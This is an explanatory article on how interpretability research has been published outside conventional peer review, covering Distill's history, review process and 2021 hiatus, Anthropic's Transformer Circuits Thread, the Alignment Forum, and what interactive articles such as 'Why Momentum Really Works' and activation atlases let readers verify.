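# Publishing Interpretability Research Outside Conventional Peer Review: Distill, the Transformer Circuits Thread and the Alignment Forum

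## Which publishing channels grew up around interpretability research?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of machine learning research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. A network learns its procedure during training, which adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good. Because no engineer wrote that procedure, researchers have to recover it from the weights. In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) call this reverse engineering and describe the goal as a complete account of the computation, potentially as explicit as pseudocode.

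Many of the best-known results in interpretability research first came out on a laboratory's own website or on a discussion forum rather than in a journal or at a conference. The main channels since 2017 have been Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal that stopped taking submissions in 2021; the Transformer Circuits Thread, a website where the AI company Anthropic publishes its interpretability research; and two linked forums, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

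### Features, circuits and sparse autoencoders

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Zoom In* that features correspond to directions, which are weighted combinations of the neurons in one layer, though sometimes a single neuron is enough. Their examples come from InceptionV1, an image-recognition network with around 10,000 neurons. In one early layer, a family of neurons responds to curved edges with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron responds most strongly to a different orientation, and a curve at that orientation is a feature.

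A circuit is a group of connected network components that together carry out an identifiable computation. In InceptionV1, features for wheels and windows feed into a feature for cars, and those features and the weights between them make up a small circuit. In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the team put their explanation of curve neurons to a fairly demanding test. They set the weights of artificial neurons by hand to implement the algorithm they believed the natural ones use, then compared the two sets on synthetic curves. The artificial neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

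Olah and colleagues also showed a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Researchers call neurons that respond to several different things polysemantic. The usual explanation has been superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by using a different, overlapping combination of neurons for each feature. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a blog post of September 2026, gives a toy example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread".

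A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for undoing this overlap. It is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations (the values its neurons take on a given input) as a few active features out of many. If x is the list of activations in one layer, the SAE approximates it as

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

where each d is a fixed direction standing for one feature and each f is the strength of that feature on this input. Training rewards a close approximation and penalises active features, so that nearly all the f values are zero for any one input. In the toy example, the SAE would turn "neurons 1 and 2 are firing" into "cat is present".

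Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) became famous after Anthropic's researchers applied one in 2023 to a very small language model with 512 neurons and found, among many other features, one that seemed to stand for God. Astral Codex Ten reports that closer looks at such features were disappointing, because a "God" feature might also fire on any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or on text with no evident connection.

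### The ordinary route to publication

Peer review here means assessment by independent experts, organised by a journal or conference, that decides whether a paper is accepted. In machine learning the organiser is usually a conference. The three largest general ones, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, each have one main submission deadline a year. Several reviewers write reports on each paper, the authors reply, and senior reviewers and programme chairs decide whether to accept it. The decision comes roughly three to four months after the deadline. A rejected paper has to wait for another conference's deadline, so getting accepted on the second attempt can easily take most of a year.

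Readers seldom wait that long, because most authors also post a preprint, a paper made public before or without peer review, usually on the free repository arXiv. People who work on a paper's subject have often read it by the time a conference accepts it.

Most authors also ask colleagues for comments before they submit or post their work. Colleagues who give this informal review have no power to reject the work. Distill (2021), an essay by the journal's editors, described informal review as often quicker and more useful than formal review, since authors have a strong incentive to organise it promptly. The editors were not neutral, because they were explaining why they had lost faith in running a journal.

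### From Distill to the Transformer Circuits Thread

Distill was founded to publish articles with working interactive diagrams, which neither conferences nor arXiv accommodated. Carter and Olah (2017) launched the journal in collaboration with OpenAI, DeepMind, YC Research and others, and announced it in *Distill*, a post of 20 March 2017 on Google's research blog. They argued that explanatory and interactive work did not count as a real academic contribution as long as no venue would publish it.

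Distill used a new format but was run much like a conventional journal. It had an ISSN (the registration number of a periodical), and its articles had DOIs (permanent identifiers for scholarly works). According to Distill, an editor first judged whether a submission was a good fit, which took about one to four weeks, and then brought in external reviewers for a review that took about one to three months. The editors rejected many submissions, including some they thought other venues might well publish.

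On 10 March 2020 Distill opened the Circuits thread, a series of linked research articles on one subject, published over time at one address. It began with *Zoom In* and had grown to nine articles by April 2021. Distill told readers to regard the thread's contents as early-stage exploratory research. Anyone could suggest an article in an open Slack channel. Authors already in the thread decided whether to include it, and an uninvolved editor stepped in only if they disagreed. The articles carried Distill's name and DOIs but were admitted through a less strict process than the journal's full papers, so citing *Zoom In* as ordinary peer-reviewed work slightly overstates its status.

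Distill's volunteer editors were worn out and put the journal on hiatus on 2 July 2021. Five months later Anthropic, which Chris Olah had helped to found that year, opened its own site, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*. The team wrote in the site's introduction that they would previously have submitted to Distill but, with Distill on hiatus, followed the example of the researcher David Ha, who built websites for his projects. The new thread moved from vision networks to transformers, the type of network behind current language models. According to RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, an automated relay of the site's feed, exercises and some rough recorded talks came first, on 17 December 2021, and the first full research article, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, followed on 22 December.

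The Distill thread and the Transformer Circuits Thread are separate publications, though they are easy to confuse because they share a subject, a visual style and several authors, and Anthropic's index lists the Distill thread as its earliest entry. Distill was a peer-reviewed journal whose editors could refuse a paper. The Transformer Circuits Thread instead consists of lab-hosted articles, which are research articles that a laboratory publishes on a website it controls. Neither lab-hosted articles nor forum posts need an outside editor's approval before publication.

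Anthropic added an even lighter format, the Circuits Update, on 24 May 2023. Each update collects short preliminary notes from the interpretability team, which asks readers to give them about as much weight as a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Someone other than the writers checks at least some of the notes. In *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) credit Joshua Batson as editor, and Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) credit Nick Turner. The series is nominally monthly, but RSS Parrot lists 19 issues for the 38 months from May 2023 to June 2026, or one every two months.

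### The forums

LessWrong is a public discussion site, and the Alignment Forum is its companion for research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Interpretability posts have appeared there throughout the period and serve several purposes.

Some contributions to the forum are comments on work published elsewhere. In a discussion of *Zoom In*, one reader praised circuits as a possible foundation for the whole field. Another raised Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells governed by simple rules, in which any single square is trivial to predict but the whole pattern takes a great deal of computation. This is a serious objection to the idea that understanding a network's small parts adds up to understanding the network, and it appeared outside Distill's review system.

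Others are replications, in which people try to reproduce someone else's published result. Anthropic released an article on crosscoders, a relative of the SAE that can compare two models, on 25 October 2024. GreaterWrong, an alternative interface for reading LessWrong, lists a post dated 27 October that presents an open-source replication. No conference could have published a replication within two days, though the speed doesn't show how thorough it was.

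Established laboratories also use the forums as their main outlet. Smith and seven colleagues (2025) used a forum post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, to announce that Google DeepMind's team had turned away from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems that bear more directly on safety. The post is part of the team's ongoing series of progress updates.

The channels increasingly overlap. In October 2026, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described in a few paragraphs of *Circuits Updates* an improved method for reading out the concepts in a model's intermediate layers. They referred readers to LessWrong for the experiments and to Neuronpedia for an interactive demonstration.

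### The channels compared

The table compares these channels with ordinary conference publication. "Typical delay" means the time spent waiting for someone else's decision once the work is ready.

| Channel | Who decides to publish | Who comments beforehand | Typical delay | Can the text change? | Where criticism appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference paper | Programme chairs, on reviewers' advice | Independent reviewers; colleagues, if the authors ask | Three to four months per attempt; almost none for the preprint | Preprint: yes, in numbered versions. Proceedings version: rarely | Reviewers' reports, which some conferences make public; later papers |
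| Distill article (2017–2021) | A Distill editor | External reviewers whom the editor picks | One to four weeks, then one to three months; highly variable | Yes, with a public revision history | Public issues on GitHub; the article's margin, if the author leaves a serious point unanswered |
| Distill Circuits thread (2020–2021) | Earlier authors in the thread, or an uninvolved editor if they disagree | Participants in an open Slack channel | No set period | Yes | GitHub issues; expert commentary within the thread |
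| Transformer Circuits article (since 2021) | Anthropic's interpretability team | Colleagues, and outsiders whom the authors approach | None from outside | Yes, at Anthropic's discretion | Mostly elsewhere: forums, other papers, social media |
| Circuits Update (since 2023) | Anthropic's interpretability team | A colleague acting as editor, at least for some notes | None from outside | Yes, at Anthropic's discretion | Mostly elsewhere |
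| LessWrong or Alignment Forum post | The author, within the site's moderation rules | Anyone the author asks, possibly nobody | Little or none | Yes, by the author | Comments directly under the post |

An article published after a short delay can still have taken a long time to prepare. Distill warned authors that writing and illustrating an article often took more than 100 hours, and a laboratory can spend just as long on one that no outsider will review.

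The last column, post-publication review, probably matters most to a reader trying to judge a result. It means public criticism, replication or correction after a work has appeared. All of these channels permit it, but they differ in whether a reader will come across it. A serious unanswered objection to a Distill article could be displayed beside the text. An objection to a lab-hosted article is usually somewhere else, so a reader has to know to look for it. Criticism of a forum post is easy to see, but someone has to write it. The DeepMind post drew 41 comments, while a 2023 post on GreaterWrong's list, about a single component of a four-layer transformer, drew none.

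### Who runs such sites in 2026

Anthropic's thread is still active. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced there on 3 December that the team had shifted from its long-term goal of fully understanding networks to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic's alignment researchers have a separate team blog, which the company's *Alignment* page links to. Neuronpedia, which hosts interactive interpretability tools, also has a blog.

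Goodfire, an interpretability company, publishes on its own research site. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) appeared there on 10 November with an explorable atlas of neurons and a ready-made citation naming Goodfire as the publisher. It accompanies an earlier piece by Nick Cammarata, one of the original Distill Circuits authors, who now works at Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence for superposition and that most neurons in large language models have one central function.

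If Cammarata is right, the standard explanation of polysemantic neurons needs substantial revision. People first judged his claim on social media and in newsletters. In October, the blogger thezvi collected reactions in *I Can See Everything*, ranging from OpenAI staff calling it a historic moment to interpretability researchers calling it fine. He thought the claim was a solid contribution but overstated in places.

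The Alignment Journal, a new venue, has instead adopted a formal review process. It has a board of eight senior editors at launch and introduced its organisation and staff in a post on the Alignment Forum.

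## How did Distill work, and why did it stop?

Distill's founders believed that researchers would produce more explanations, visualisations and interactive articles if a journal published them. The editors later described Distill as an adapter between traditional and online scientific publishing. Authors would do unconventional work, the journal would give it a conventional label, and universities would reward it like any other paper.

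Without such a journal, researchers with an interactive piece often wrote a second, ordinary paper about it so that they had something to cite. Distill's founders called these "proxy papers" in *Machine Learning Research Should Be Clear, Dynamic and Vivid*, the text of the journal's home page, and objected that they created extra work.

Chris Olah also gave personal reasons on his blog, colah (2017). People had read his explanations of machine learning more than two million times, and some university courses used them, but he still felt the work was somehow illegitimate because it mostly explained other people's discoveries. He came to think of such work as reducing "research debt", the burden that builds up when a field rushes out results without explaining them well. He also wanted a neutral place to publish. He argued that a personal blog gives its owner too much credit and an organisation's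 blog excludes outside collaborators.

### The founders and their critics

The founding editors were Carter and Olah, who both worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. A steering committee supported them. One of its members, Michael Nielsen of YC Research, announced the journal on Y Combinator's blog. Distill launched in March 2017 but had been publishing informally since September 2016.

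Carter and Olah called Distill an independent organisation, but some outsiders saw it as Google's from the start. *Google Launches New Machine Learning Journal* (Russell, 2017), published on the trade site HPCwire two days after the launch, described it as a Google project.

The most detailed criticism came 15 months later, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). Kent Anderson, a publishing executive who had founded the blog, counted ten published items and 26 authors, of whom 21 worked for Google and 12 were editors of the journal. Google owned the web domain, and Anderson found no sign that Distill existed as a separate legal entity. He emailed the editors and a member of the advisory board and got no reply. He wrote that it was tempting to dismiss Distill as a "corporate vanity journal".

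Anderson counted author credits, so his 12 "authors" were three people. Olah co-wrote six articles, Shan Carter five and Arvind Satyanarayan one. Satyanarayan became an editor only after his article was published. Even so, people who edited the journal at some point held nearly half of its author credits, which is a lot for a journal that promised independent judgement.

Another blogger, Downes, replied that The Scholarly Kitchen largely spoke for publishers and that researchers already took Distill seriously. That may well have been true, but it doesn't answer Anderson's complaint about who was judging whose work. Distill's editors acknowledged the difficulty two months later.

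### How an article got through review

Distill ran its reviews on GitHub, a service that programmers use to store files and keep a record of every change. Each project on GitHub has its own repository, and people discuss faults and suggestions in numbered threads called issues. As Distill explained to authors, a submission went through these steps:

1. The authors wrote the article as a web page, put it in a GitHub repository, which they could keep private, and emailed the editors.
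2. An editor decided whether the article looked like a fit.
3. If it did, the editor chose outside reviewers according to the expertise the article needed. The reviewers' comments and the authors' answers went into the repository's issues.
4. If the editor accepted the article, Distill took over the repository and made it public, along with the reviews. Authors of rejected work could choose whether to show theirs.
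5. Readers could then open new issues, and Distill's moderators oversaw them.

Reviewers filled in a worksheet with eleven scores from 1 to 5. One was for the significance of the contribution, five were for communication and five were for scientific integrity, which included how well the evidence supported the claims and how easily someone could replicate or falsify the results. According to the worksheet, Distill welcomed "thoughtful conjecture as long as it is clearly presented as such". Reviewers were to judge significance relative to an article's length, so a short piece on a narrow subject could still score well.

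Publishing the reviews was an advantage over journals that keep them private, because readers could see what the reviewers had objected to and how the authors had dealt with it. Distill's system worked less well for comments after publication. In *Distilling Research at Scale*, a retrospective for the Topos Institute, Oderinwale (2025) found GitHub issues clumsy and poorly suited to precise feedback. She doubted that a better interface alone would attract many more comments, because most papers on alphaXiv, a site built for commenting on preprints, have none.

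Distill reviewed its earliest articles informally, before it adopted an official policy. The policy also let the editors publish editorials, commentary and invited pieces without peer review if they marked them clearly. Distill can therefore fairly be called a peer-reviewed journal, but readers can't infer from that how any particular article was checked.

### Editors as teachers

The most unusual part of the original process was that editors coached authors to improve their drafts, because few researchers could write, design and program an interactive article. This could take 20 to 80 unpaid hours per article, on top of an ordinary research job, according to the editors' progress report of 14 August 2018 (Distill, 2018). The same editor then had to decide whether to accept the article. Some editors found it paralysing to do both jobs, and some authors waited a long time for an indecisive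 review.

The report introduced two main changes. Distill dropped its mentoring policy and judged complete articles as submitted. It also set up a procedure for conflicts of interest. An editor who had written an article, or could not be objective about it, took no part in reviewing it. Instead, the editors appointed an "acting editor", a researcher in the relevant field with no close ties to the authors, and named that person publicly if the article was accepted. They had previously found independent editors through the steering committee, with particular help from Ian Goodfellow, but they needed them too often to keep asking.

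Distill's editors seem to have kept teaching authors after the change. Sam Greydanus published a Distill article on reinforcement learning more than a year later, and in *The Paths Perspective on Value Learning* (Greydanus, 2020) he said the editors had spent a lot of time teaching him the necessary skills. He started his draft over a couple of times and found the process painful, but still recommended it. He advised authors to expect both the writing and the review to take about twice as long as for a conference paper. Conference decisions take three to four months, so his estimate implies six to eight months in review, compared with a maximum of about four on Distill's own schedule. One author's rule of thumb is weak evidence, but the editors later admitted that their reviews had become much slower.

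Distill also had a strict rule against dual submission. It refused articles substantially similar to work formally published elsewhere and was wary of work that had appeared informally. The editors thought a journal had to be the primary place of publication to make unusual work respectable, and they did not want Distill articles to look like blog posts accompanying a preprint. The rule followed from the founding theory, but it made Distill a riskier choice for authors, who could spend months on an article without being able to publish a conference paper on the same results as a fallback.

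### Twelve papers

By August 2018 Distill had published 12 papers and had more than a million unique readers. Its papers averaged 23 citations each on Google Scholar, which Distill said would put it in the top 2% of journals in the Journal Citation Reports index. The editors called the comparison somewhat unfair, because a journal that publishes very little can more easily publish only influential work. An average over 12 papers also depends heavily on one or two popular ones. The figures show that researchers were reading and citing the articles, but not whether hiring committees gave anyone credit for writing them.

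Distill published little, partly by choice. The editors considered relaxing their standards but decided that a small "bespoke" journal was fine for the foreseeable future. They were more worried that authors might hold back results until the work was polished enough for Distill, which could be bad for the field. They made no change at the time but asked readers for ideas about publishing early-stage research.

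Distill had also promised a prize for outstanding explanations, but had not awarded it by August 2018. It received 59 entries, some of them lecture series many hours long, and the editors had no good way to judge entries of that kind.

### A public discussion of one paper

In 2019 Distill experimented with reviewing a paper it had not published. The paper was a preprint on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a neural network. Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who released it on 6 May, argued that such inputs exploit real patterns in the data that help predict the right answer but that people can't see. The usual view was that adversarial examples exploit flaws in the network.

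Their most surprising experiment went roughly as follows. They altered a photograph of a dog imperceptibly until a network classified it as a cat, then labelled it "cat". They trained a new network on a collection of such pictures, in which nearly every label looks wrong to a person. The new network could still recognise unaltered photographs of cats, so it must have learnt something real from the invisible changes.

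Chris Olah and Ludwig Schubert of Distill invited researchers to respond to the preprint, choosing some who were already working on the result and others for their expertise. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) appeared three months after the preprint, with six comments and replies from the original authors. Some commenters had spent weeks on their responses.

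Two of them, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, had been sceptical, but each separately replicated the experiment with the mislabelled pictures. Nobody reported a failed replication. Ilyas and colleagues had helped by releasing their code, models and data.

The commenters also found limits to the claim. Goh suspected that the altered pictures might contain faint traces of ordinary visible patterns, which would be a less interesting explanation for the result. He found that these traces contributed a little in one version of the experiment and found no evidence that they did in the other. Nakkiran built adversarial examples that taught a new network nothing about real pictures, so at least some adversarial examples are simply flaws. Eric Wallace showed that a network can also learn from another network's ordinary mistakes, which suggests that the original result is one case of a more general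 effect. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) said the comments had refined their understanding of the subject.

The same paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), also went through ordinary review at NeurIPS, which accepted it. In a one-paragraph official summary of the reviews, NeurIPS called the paper very good, reported that all the reviewers had agreed early on its merits, and asked the authors to make the changes they had proposed, some of them only if there was space. The conference had to decide whether the paper was good enough to accept, and its reviewers and Distill's commenters would probably have agreed on that. The commenters also provided replications and showed more clearly where the paper's claim stopped being true.

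Distill's format would be hard to apply widely, however. The paper was already famous, its experiments were easy to rerun, and each commenter got a citable publication in return. Most papers would not attract six experts willing to spend weeks commenting on them.

### The Circuits thread

The Circuits thread opened in March 2020 and was a more direct response to the worry about early results. Threads were meant to carry both short articles and criticism from experts in neighbouring fields. The editors planned to try two threads before judging the format. By that summer, the Circuits thread's Slack channel had more than 300 members.

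Earlier authors in the thread decided what to include, but this rule could not apply to *Zoom In* because it was the first article. Two of the people who wrote it, Olah and Carter, were founding editors of Distill. A notice at the top describes the thread as an experimental format for invited short articles, and Distill's policy allowed invited articles to skip peer review.

The acknowledgements also suggest that review was informal. Olah and colleagues thank more than 60 people and identify none of them as a reviewer for the journal. The authors credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 on tuning curves, which plot how strongly a neuron responds as a stimulus varies, and they think his advice made the work much stronger. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021), a later article in the thread, thanks three people for comments on a draft and also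 names no reviewers. Journals often keep reviewers anonymous, so there may have been some, but all the visible evidence suggests that the thread relied on comments from colleagues and participants.

*Zoom In* was open about how uncertain its conclusions were. Its central section is headed "Three Speculative Claims":

- Features are the basic units of neural networks, and researchers can study them rigorously.
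- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also study rigorously.
- Similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks. The authors call this universality.

The list followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two are still part of biology, but the third, that cells form rather like crystals, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues thought it useful to state a strong version of an idea even if it might also turn out to be wrong.

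The evidence for the three claims was uneven. *Zoom In* gave seven arguments for the curve neurons, but described its evidence for universality as only anecdotal. That evidence came from a couple of simple features that kept turning up in several vision networks. Schubert and colleagues later added to it by studying neurons that respond where fine detail on one side of an image patch meets blur on the other. They found these neurons in four networks, always between 29% and 33% of the way through the layers. This is good evidence for one feature, which *Zoom In* had already reported in several networks, but it doesn't show that most other features are universal.

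The labels seem to have worked on at least some readers. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, recommended *Zoom In* on LessWrong because Olah and colleagues had made "specific, concrete, testable claims" that people might build a field on. He is among the people thanked in the article, so he was not entirely an outsider.

### The editors' case for stopping

On 2 July 2021 the editors announced that the journal would pause. Olah, Nick Cammarata, Sam Greydanus and Janelle Tam drafted the statement, arguing that the journal format itself hindered what they wanted to do.

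The editors' most important claim was that the theory behind Distill's founding had failed. They now thought that liberal institutions take a good article seriously wherever it appears, and that Distill's ISSN had not persuaded conservative ones. They also thought that authors were held back by the effort an interactive article takes and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it needs, rather than by the lack of a venue, as they had once believed.

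Distill offered no survey or case histories to support this claim, so it is best read as the impression of people who had talked to many authors. The journal's small output fits their explanation, but Distill also rejected many submissions, reviewed slowly and barred authors from publishing the same work at a conference. Each would have kept numbers down even if plenty of people had been able to write for it. Looking back four years later, Oderinwale agrees that academic incentives had hardly changed, but concludes instead that funders and universities need to change how they measure research. She also wants future projects to keep issuing DOIs, as Distill did.

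The editors' account of mentoring is more convincing, because the same complaint appears in their 2018 report. They explained that teaching through a journal reaches authors too late, when the foundations of the article are already fixed, and commits editors to helping everyone who submits. Editors who had championed an author for months might then have to reject the work. Sometimes an editor had contributed so much that the author offered co-authorship, and accepting would have meant judging their own paper. These problems are a strong argument against having the same person teach and judge, but a weaker one against journals, since most journals never try to teach authors design, and Distill could have given the two jobs to different people with enough volunteers.

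In the statement, the editors firmly defended publishing their own articles in Distill. Few people had both the skill and the interest to write for the journal, they said, so it was natural that some of them also edited it. They considered these articles a public good but had held several back because critics saw them as a sign of corruption. They argued that if a structure makes a public good look corrupt, the structure is probably flawed.

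This is reasonable up to a point, but readers who worried about editors' articles had reason to ask whether anyone could have rejected one. Using an acting editor addressed that concern fairly well. Self-publication removes the appearance of corruption only because nobody claims that the decision to publish was independent.

Neutrality was another reason for having a journal, but the editors thought there was an easier way to get it. Collaborators from several institutions could give an article its own website, so that it didn't appear on any one institution's blog. That works for single articles, but Olah's next venue, the Transformer Circuits Thread, belongs to Anthropic. It therefore has the disadvantage he described in 2017, when he wrote that organisational blogs exclude outsiders.

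The statement then turns to publishing in general and predicts that most papers will be self-published, perhaps with separate organisations reviewing them afterwards. Self-publication is fast and allows any format, and a paper doesn't have to fit the scope of an existing journal. The editors conceded that review by a journal has benefits too:

- It can protect against misinformation and results that don't replicate.
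- It saves readers time by filtering out papers that aren't worth reading.
- It gives feedback to junior researchers who may have no other source of it.
- It pushes rival groups to answer each other's criticism.
- When authors and reviewers don't know each other's names, it may make decisions fairer.

Their reply was mainly about errors. They doubted that peer review catches many of them, and pointed out that most papers have only a handful of readers, largely the same people who would be asked to review them. They thought it would be better to concentrate on important or controversial papers, citing the discussion articles, where reviewers had put in "orders of magnitude more energy" than usual. The 2019 discussion supports them, but someone has to notice that a paper is important before anyone can concentrate on it.

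They had much less to say about junior researchers and fairness. They suspected that journals weren't very effective at supporting either, and hoped to free up energy for better methods, which they did not describe. This is the weakest part of the statement. The informal review they preferred depends on knowing people who will read a draft. *Zoom In* could draw on dozens of researchers at OpenAI and leading universities, but a student with no connections may well get expert comments only from a journal.

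The immediate reason Distill stopped was volunteer burnout, which the editors attributed to conflicting goals and standards they could not meet. They had spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, about as much work as writing a short article of their own. If each of the 12 papers published by August 2018 took the 20 to 80 hours they reported, the total would be 240 to 960 hours of unpaid editing, not counting rejected submissions or prize entries. That workload is enough to explain why a few volunteers could not continue, whether or not the editors' theory of publishing is right.

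The editors considered handing the journal to someone else but decided against it. They felt protective of what they called Distill's "vision and quirkiness" and preferred to preserve the journal as it was rather than let the editing get worse.

### The journal since 2021

The pause was supposed to last a year, but could be extended indefinitely. Papers already under review could go ahead, and existing threads could add articles. Distill now describes its hiatus as indefinite and accepts no submissions, and its home page describes it as a journal that operated from 2016 to 2021.

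The editors left partly because they thought Distill might be discouraging other people from starting something similar, but Oderinwale still found no successor in 2025. Newer venues have since taken up parts of the problem. She points out that each article needed a subject specialist, a web developer and an expert in visualisation, and that the team never made its methods easy enough for others to copy.

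The published articles are still online. The template used to format them is open source, and the editors encouraged authors to keep using it on their own websites or for submissions to VISxAI, a workshop on visual explanations of AI.

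## What do interactive articles let a reader check?

A web page can run a program, so readers of an interactive article can change a setting and watch the result, look through other examples, or rerun an experiment. A PDF shows every reader the same figures, with settings and examples fixed by the authors. Conlen (2021) reused a 2020 Distill article as a chapter of his doctoral dissertation, *Authoring and Publishing Interactive Articles*. The online article had a simulation of flocking birds, with sliders for the number of birds and their behaviour. The dissertation is a PDF, so it has a still picture and a caption explaining what readers could do online.

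### Moving a slider

Gabriel Goh wrote *Why Momentum Really Works*, an article that Distill's editors held up as a model of the format. Its subject is gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network. The method changes the weights a little at a time in the direction that reduces the error fastest:

new w = w − α × (slope at w)

Here w is the list of weights and α is the step size. Momentum adds a memory of earlier steps:

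new z = β × z + (slope at w)

new w = w − α × (new z)

The number β sets how much of the earlier movement carries over. If β is 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent.

Goh studied both methods on a bowl-shaped function that he could solve exactly. The error splits into independent components, each with its own steepness λ (an eigenvalue). Every step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies each component by 1 − αλ. One of Goh's diagrams shows three components, with λ equal to 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and has a slider for α.

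When α is small, the steep component vanishes quickly and the shallow one hardly shrinks. Raising α speeds up the shallow component but eventually makes the steep one overshoot. The best α makes the two shrink at the same rate, and readers can find it with the slider. Goh then derives its formula, α = 2/(λ₁ + λₙ), where λ₁ is the smallest steepness and λₙ the largest. In this example, the best α is about 1.98, and the slowest components shrink by about 2% per step. With momentum and the best values of α and β, they shrink by about 18% per step in the long run.

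According to Distill, Goh also discovered while building the diagram that momentum "flattens the spectrum of eigenvalues" in surprising ways. The editors gave no details, but Goh's equations suggest they meant that momentum evens out how fast the components shrink. Without momentum, at the best step size, the middle component shrinks by about 20% per step and the other two by only 2%. With momentum at its best settings, all three shrink at the same long-run rate. An author can draw a static figure from what they already believe, but a working diagram must compute a result for every setting, including ones the author never considered.

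However, the sliders only work on the function Goh chose. He argues that this function is rich enough to reproduce how momentum behaves locally in real problems. He may be right, but readers can't test the claim by moving the sliders.

### Browsing a network

Some interactive articles let readers look around inside a trained network. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, made a kind of map of InceptionV1, the image-recognition network that the Circuits thread later studied. They built it in four steps:

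1. They ran a million photographs through the network and recorded the activations at one random position in each.
2. They used UMAP, an algorithm that reduces long lists of numbers to two dimensions, to place similar activations near each other on a flat map.
3. They divided the map into a grid and averaged the activations in each square.
4. For each average they made a feature visualisation, which is an image that a computer generates to activate a chosen part of a vision network strongly.

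Readers can browse maps of many of the network's layers and see which areas support a particular answer, such as "fireboat". In the map of a middle layer, animal heads appear at the top left, with fur, legs, bare ground and open water further down. The authors admitted cherry-picking the examples in their comparison of fireboats and streetcars, but provided an explorable version so readers could look at the rest.

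They also used the atlas to make predictions. When they compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", they noticed an image that seemed to combine the red stitching on a baseball with a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. They pasted a small baseball onto a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's answer changed to great white shark.

A single picture could be a fluke, so the authors tested sets of ten such patches on 1,000 photographs from the relevant class. The patches produced the intended wrong answer in about two in five photographs, or about half with the best choice of corner and size. The authors also tried patches of random noise, to check that the first patches weren't just covering up the animal. These results are better evidence than the baseball picture because they include the failures, although the authors tested only one network.

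A display that readers can browse in full still depends on how it was made. Carter, Armstrong and colleagues warned that the atlas can change a lot with the algorithm's settings, and that a badly chosen grid size can hide important features in the averages. They also tried standard methods for clustering activations, but found the resulting images "subjectively worse and less interpretable". They had other reasons to prefer a grid, such as being able to zoom in. Still, choosing a method partly because its images are easier to interpret can make a network look more orderly than it is.

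More recent tools, such as Goodfire's atlas of neurons, do the same for language models. Since 2025 Anthropic has also published attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. Readers can click on a feature, look at texts that activate it and decide whether the authors' label fits. The authors choose which prompts to publish, so a tougher test is for readers to generate graphs for their own prompts, which they can do on Neuronpedia.

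### Rerunning an experiment

Many authors release their code, but getting someone else's code to run can take hours or days. Several Distill articles linked their diagrams to notebooks, web pages containing code that a reader can run and edit in a browser. A reader could reproduce a diagram, change the code and sometimes get the result of a new experiment within minutes. Distill's editors called this "active reproducibility", meaning that authors make it convenient, as well as technically possible, to reproduce their work.

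By August 2018, more than 6,000 readers had opened the notebooks, around 3% of those who had viewed the articles that linked to them. That implies roughly 200,000 readers in all. Distill counted everyone who opened a notebook, including any who closed it without running anything. But if just 1% of the 6,000 tried to refute a result, that would be 60 people, whereas conference papers typically get only a few reviewers, who often don't run the code at all.

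Notebooks are a limited check because they run the authors' own code, so a reader who reruns one unchanged may repeat the authors' mistake. They are most useful when readers change the input. The activation atlas notebook, for example, let readers compare any two classes and look for new patches.

### Chosen examples and typical ones

The most serious objection to articles built around pictures is that authors pick the pictures. The cover of Distill's 2017 article on feature visualisation is full of vivid images that are easy to describe. Readers can compare them with a less selective display on OpenAI Microscope, a website that shows visualisations of neurons from several vision networks. Images from deep layers there tend to be much murkier, and it is often hard to say what the neuron responds to.

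The comparison is entirely fair only if the images come from the same network and layer. A random image from Inception-v4, a later and larger network, may look worse than the 2017 cover partly because the networks differ. But the underlying problem is real, as some simple arithmetic shows.

Suppose a layer has 500 neurons and the authors want 20 clear pictures for a cover. They can find 20 whether 10% or 90% of the neurons produce clear pictures, so a reader can't tell from the cover which is true. If the authors picked 20 neurons at random, a reader would expect about two clear pictures in the first case and 18 in the second. A display of all 500 neurons is better still, because readers can draw their own sample and don't have to trust the authors to have drawn it fairly.

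The problem is worse for circuits because a network contains far more possible groups of neurons than neurons. Researchers who look through enough groups will, by chance, find some whose connections seem to make sense. Readers therefore need to know how many groups the researchers examined and how they chose the ones they published. Selection can also distort research over time, because if people judge methods by their best pictures, the field will favour methods that occasionally give excellent results over more reliable ones.

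People usually defend examples as a way to build intuition, which is a good reason to include them. Few readers could learn what a curve neuron is from 500 unlabelled images, and papers in every field put their clearest result in the first figure. Examples become a problem when an author treats a series of them as a measurement.

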